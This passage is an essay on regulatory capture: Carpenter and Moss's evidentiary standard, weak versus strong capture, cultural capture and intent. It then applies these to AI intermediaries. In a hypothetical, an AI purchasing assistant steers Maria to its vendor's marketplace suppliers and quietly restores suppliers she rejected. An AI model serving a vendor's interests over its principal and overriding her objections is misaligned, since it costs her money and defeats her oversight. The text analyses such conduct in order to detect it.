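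Independence from politicians doesn't protect a central bank from other influences, though. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks, so their staff probably meet far more bankers than borrowers. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how the US Federal Reserve declined to enforce consumer protection laws against certain lenders that belonged to banking groups. Voters could do little about this refusal, and the usual argument for independence doesn't justify it.

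People who bind themselves in advance want their later objections ignored. Farah owns shares in an index fund and knows that she panics, so she tells her AI agent to wait 30 days before carrying out any order to sell. The market falls by 20% in a week, she orders the agent to sell everything, and it refuses. The agent is following her earlier instruction, as Bob followed Andrea's when he kept the keys to her alcohol cupboard.

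But Farah may have lost her job and need the money for rent, so her rule should have a way out that she can't easily use in a panic. The 30-day limit is one, and she could also name a friend who can release her sooner. If the fund company suggested the rule, its claim to be protecting her from herself deserves less trust, because it earns a fee for every day she stays invested.

A news feed can pass the tests that Lena's trustee fails. A reader can delete the app in a second, and she may be a good judge of journalism. The feed can still serve advertisers at her expense, because she never sees the better articles it leaves out and so has no reason to delete it. She needs to know what the ranking is designed to maximise and to see a sample of the articles it leaves out. Making the app even easier to delete wouldn't help her.

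So when a principal lacks one of these powers, or has no reason to use it, it makes sense to look for someone else who can make up for this. If nobody can, the missing power should count for much more.

### What it takes to show regulatory capture

Scholars of regulation have argued for decades about how much evidence is needed to conclude that a regulator no longer serves the public. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, critics across the political spectrum blamed regulatory capture, often showing little more than that it was plausible.

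Carpenter and Moss set a strict standard. On their definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately acts to turn it, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own. They want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- say what the public interest is, in a way that others could show to be mistaken
- show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted
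- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

It is hard to show that an agency has stopped serving the public, because almost any policy has some public-spirited justification. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the goals that elected legislators wrote into law as a benchmark. Investigators can then compare the agency's decisions with those goals, though this won't help if the industry also influenced the law.

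Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture too often, mainly because they treat a benefit to the industry as proof. The economist George Stigler encouraged this by telling researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained and who lost. But Roger Noll, another economist, pointed out that every regulation makes somebody better off, so researchers who look for a winner will almost certainly find one. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, adds that when an agency's decisions match an industry's wishes, the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing.

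Something like this seems to have happened in 1927, when the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting. Later writers treated the decision as a classic case of capture, in which existing broadcasters kept out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *Conclusion*, the final chapter of their book, that a closer look at the records found essentially no evidence for this. Wallach writes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, that radio engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want to lose frequencies. Broadcasters disagreed with one another, and some were the strongest supporters of opening more frequencies.

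The Olney letter of 1892, which Carpenter and Moss use as an example of evidence that suggests much more than it proves, helps a little with the third requirement. It shows that a railroad lawyer saw how the Interstate Commerce Commission could be useful. But a lawyer trying to calm a nervous client might have written the same letter about a commission that later caused the railroads a lot of trouble.

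Accusations of capture are weak evidence too. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* points out that scholars have failed to find an objective way to identify capture because the usual definitions depend on value judgments. Two groups can therefore look at the same rule and sincerely disagree about whether an industry captured the agency that wrote it.

Even well-documented misconduct may not explain an agency's policy. Officials at the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill, took bribes and gifts from the industry. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, considers the agency a clear case of capture. But Moss and Carpenter cite research by Christopher Carrigan, who found that voters and legislators had also pushed the agency to favour oil production. Shapiro also notes that the agency had to promote drilling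 as well as make it safe. Honest officials with the same instructions might have made many of the same decisions, although they would presumably have inspected rigs more carefully.

### Weak and strong capture

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the regulation still does more good than harm. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency.

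Moss and Carpenter express this with a simple formula. If *B* is the benefit of a regulation, *K* its cost and *C* the loss from capture, then capture is strong when

*B* − *K* − *C* < η

Here η is the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Suppose η is zero and a food safety agency prevents €100 million of illness a year at a cost of €60 million. If the industry's influence costs the public €15 million a year, the agency still provides a net benefit of €25 million, so capture is weak. If that influence costs €50 million, the agency causes a net loss of €10 million, so capture is strong.

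An industry can therefore have great influence without capture being strong. If the agency prevented €500 million of illness, the public could lose €300 million to the industry's influence and still be €140 million better off with the agency than without it.

Removing regulation can also give the industry what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms get regulators to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. They think this has become more common than firms using rules to keep out competitors. If meat producers have persuaded an agency to inspect them less, abolishing inspections would give them even more of what they sought. When corrosive capture is strong, Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the agency, as France did with its medicines regulator after a drug scandal.

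An intermediary's replacement may have the same weakness, however. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, asks what would happen if Congress made the detailed decisions that it now leaves to agencies. Politicians from Iowa, a farming state, tend to join the agriculture committees, so farmers might have as much influence in Congress as they do over agencies. Courts have a similar problem, because frequent litigants tend to do better than those who go to court once. Likewise, if a client dismisses a disloyal adviser, the next one may earn the same commissions.

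### What a high bar lets through

Wallach calls the definition of capture in Carpenter and Moss's book "exceptionally demanding" and points out that the two editors can't name a case that clearly meets it. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled which airlines could enter the American market, comes closest, but they doubt the proof even there. They accept that their standard may miss real cases of capture because they think false accusations are much more common.

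Kwak, who wrote a chapter of the same book, isn't satisfied with this. He describes the case of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's main regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant the fees had to comply only with the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Smiley lost.

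Kwak concedes that this doesn't prove capture, even though it looks like a regulator doing a bank a favour. Sparing banks from 50 different sets of rules might have made credit cheaper, so the regulator could have believed it was serving the public. The financial crisis doesn't prove capture either, because a reasonable policy can turn out badly.

Kwak argues that an industry can also influence regulators without bribing them or winning an argument, because regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, participants offered more money to people wrongly presented as the stars of a trivia quiz. He also describes how staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution in 2010. An employee of the institution's regulator was in the room too, and replied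 "No, I'm one of you" when an executive from the institution mistook them for one of the visitors.

Kwak calls this cultural capture and says it will usually be impossible to prove that it decided the outcome. He still thinks ignoring it would be a mistake, since an agency that guards only against bribes leaves other routes to capture open. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, also reports that lobbyists on digital trade agreements helped shape what officials understood as the public interest, so capture looked like consensus.

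This argument is dangerous because no evidence could count against it. If public disputes suggest that an agency is captured, and agreement suggests that the capture is complete, then every agency counts as captured. Engstrom objects that cultural capture starts to look like an ordinary contest of ideas. Kwak admitted in a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), that the hard part of his work was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology.

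But some of these effects should be testable. An agency could give half its officials a memo on a bank's letterhead and the other half the same memo on a consumer group's. If officials found the bank's version much more convincing, the arguments couldn't explain the difference. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review, proposes 33 behavioural indicators that researchers could use for a similar purpose.

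Laws on safety and the environment usually tell an agency to protect the public as far as is reasonable, while firms usually want as little regulation as possible. As a more practical compromise, Shapiro would presume capture if the agency keeps choosing what the firms want, and let the agency defend its decisions. The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* reports that he said at a 2016 panel that such a pattern raises at least an inference of capture.

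This presumption seems fair, because the agency knows why it made its decisions and outsiders often don't. The Federal Radio Commission could easily have rebutted it by pointing to the engineers, manufacturers and amateurs who agreed with the commission. But an agency may fail to do so only because it kept poor records, so an unrebutted presumption is a better reason to investigate an agency than to abolish it.

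### Does anyone have to intend it?

Carpenter and Moss require intent because an industry can benefit from regulation by coincidence, through a mistake, or because an agency has gradually drifted from its purpose. This makes sense for an accusation against an industry, since it would be wrong to blame oil companies for an outcome they did nothing to bring about.

A takeover of goals, as defined at the start, can happen without anyone planning it or gaining from it. Merton's officials came to value rules for their own sake, and Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence over the economy even if no company or AI system set out to take it.

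Suppose a charity funds projects for homeless teenagers and uses software to rank applications by how closely they resemble those staff approved in the past. Busy staff tend to approve applications with tidy budgets, so the software ranks these higher, and staff see fewer of the others. Six years later, most of the money goes to large organisations with their own accountants. These organisations have benefited, but all they did was fill in the forms properly. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call this capture, and they would be right not to accuse anyone.

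Even so, the charity's spending now depends more on tidy budgets than on homeless teenagers. If the trustees notice and change the ranking, they have corrected an error, as Ted could with his hiring program. It becomes a takeover if they can't do that, perhaps because nobody there remembers what a promising small project looks like. Tidy budgets aren't anyone's goal if a goal has to be in someone's mind, but the charity still has a problem, because its money is consistently spent by a standard other than its own.

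Research on regulation has also moved towards defining capture without intent. *Cultural capture among regulators* defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the firms they regulate. Nicholas Short, Sophie Hill and Jacob Brown move further from the traditional picture in *What Is Ideological Capture and How Do We Measure It?* (2025), which describes experts deciding which goals regulators may consider at all. According to ProMarket's *Regulatory Capture*, they surveyed antitrust lawyers and the public and found that the usual legal standard of consumer welfare leaves out things the public cares about, such as the risk of more layoffs. The lawyers may have good reasons for leaving layoffs to other laws, so the omission alone doesn't show that they are wrong.

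Intent still matters when choosing a remedy. A company that profits from steering its customers has a reason to find another way when they block the first. The charity's software has no such incentive, so it won't work around a new ranking. A ban on secret commissions can stop a company but wouldn't help the charity, because nobody was paying anyone.

A takeover is more likely when someone stands to gain from it, and knowing who that is shows investigators where to look. It is therefore sensible to count a beneficiary as evidence but not to require one.

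### Diagnosing a purchasing assistant

Suppose Maria buys €200,000 worth of ingredients a year for her bakeries through an AI purchasing assistant. She has told it to find the lowest price for the quality she needs. The vendor that sells the assistant also runs an online marketplace and earns a commission on sales there. Maria becomes suspicious and spends a few days checking.

| Question | What Maria finds |
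|---|---|
| Who sets the goals? | She asked for the lowest price, but the assistant usually chooses marketplace suppliers, who charge about 6% more than others |
| Who holds the decision rights? | She approves every order, but sees only one supplier for each item and hasn't rejected an order in months |
| Can she dissent? | She told it to stop using 12 suppliers, and nine of them were back within a month |
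| What competence does she retain? | She can still judge flour and butter, and can get other quotes herself |
| Can she remove it? | Yes, but moving to another system would cost about €9,000 |

If the vendor never told Maria about the commission, anyone who treats undivided loyalty as the deciding criterion could stop here, because the vendor would be in breach whatever the assistant bought. Everyone else has to consider innocent explanations. Marketplace suppliers may deliver more reliably, in which case the extra 6% buys something Maria would want. The assistant may also have a fault that makes it forget which suppliers she rejected.

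The choice of suppliers and the failed objections are the most important evidence of whose goals the assistant follows. Maria's approval of every order is weak evidence, since she would probably have approved them whether or not the assistant served her goals. Her remaining skill and her ability to leave make it easier for her to find out whose goals it follows and limit how much she can lose, but they don't show whose goals those are.

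To combine them, she needs a starting estimate. Suppose investigators have found that one in ten such assistants had come to serve its vendor in ways that customers couldn't correct while they kept using it. Suppose also that 60% of those assistants prefer more expensive marketplace suppliers, compared with 15% of the others. Among 1,000 assistants, 100 would serve the vendor and 60 of those would show this sign. Of the other 900, 135 would show it too. The probability that Maria's assistant serves the vendor is therefore

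60 / (60 + 135) ≈ 31%

Takeovers are uncommon in this example, so most assistants that show the sign have not been taken over. Most people would probably guess a higher chance of takeover, because the sign is four times as likely when there has been one.

If the failed objections are also four times as likely under a takeover, and independent of the first sign, Maria can multiply the odds twice. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 4 to 9 after the first sign, and reach 16 to 9 after the second:

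16 / (16 + 9) = 64%

Independence here means that among assistants that serve the vendor, those with the first sign are no more likely than the rest to have the second, and the same is true among innocent assistants. This is plausible here because reliable deliveries would explain the choice of suppliers but not why rejected suppliers come back.

A second sign is weaker evidence when an innocent cause could explain both signs. If Maria's second sign were that the marketplace's share of her spending had risen from 45% to 80%, reliable deliveries could easily explain both this and the higher prices. Suppose that, among assistants with the first sign, 75% of those that serve the vendor also show a rising share, as do 45% of those that don't. The second sign is then only 1.67 times as likely if Maria's assistant serves the vendor, and the probability that it does rises from 31% to just 43%. If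 the second sign only restated the first, the probability would stay at 31%. Similarly, ten newspaper articles that all quote the Olney letter add no evidence beyond the letter itself.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only 2% of such assistants served their vendors, the two independent signs would raise the probability to about 25%, and if 30% did, to about 87%. This may partly explain why scholars disagree about capture. Someone who agrees with Stigler that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit needs much less further evidence in any particular case than Carpenter and Moss, who suspect that strong capture is rare.

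### Inspecting and removing

How sure Maria has to be depends on what she plans to do. If the extra 6% buys her nothing, it costs her €12,000 a year, or €24,000 over the two years she expects to keep using the assistant. Replacing it costs €9,000 whether or not she is right about it. Compared with doing nothing, replacing it is worthwhile if

*p* × 24,000 > 9,000

Here *p* is the probability of a takeover, so it has to be above 37.5%. A probability of 31% isn't enough, but 64% is.

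She could also pay an independent buyer €600 to find out whether the marketplace suppliers are worth the extra money and why the rejected ones return. If the buyer reliably gets the right answer, Maria replaces the assistant only when she should, which saves her 24,000 − 9,000 = €15,000. The inspection is worthwhile if

*p* × 15,000 > 600

This is true whenever *p* is above 4%, so an inspection would have made sense even before she noticed anything. At 64%, inspection is still the better first step. It would gain her €9,000 on average, compared with €6,360 for replacing the assistant immediately, because immediate replacement has a 36% chance of wasting €9,000.

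Maria should decide differently if waiting is dangerous. If the assistant also checked ingredients for nuts, she should stop using it for that while the buyer investigates, even if she thinks a takeover is unlikely. Suspending it makes some extra work for her, but a mistake could kill a customer.

The same reasoning helps with Shapiro's dispute with Carpenter and Moss. Investigating an agency's decisions takes fairly few resources, so a pattern of decisions that favour the industry is enough to justify it. An article in ProMarket similarly treats officials meeting disproportionately with a few companies as a preliminary indicator of capture. Abolishing an agency may leave people without protection for years, so it should require evidence much closer to the three-part standard. Carpenter supports a proposal for inspectors general, who audit American government agencies from within, to look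 for capture, but worries that they already have too much to do.
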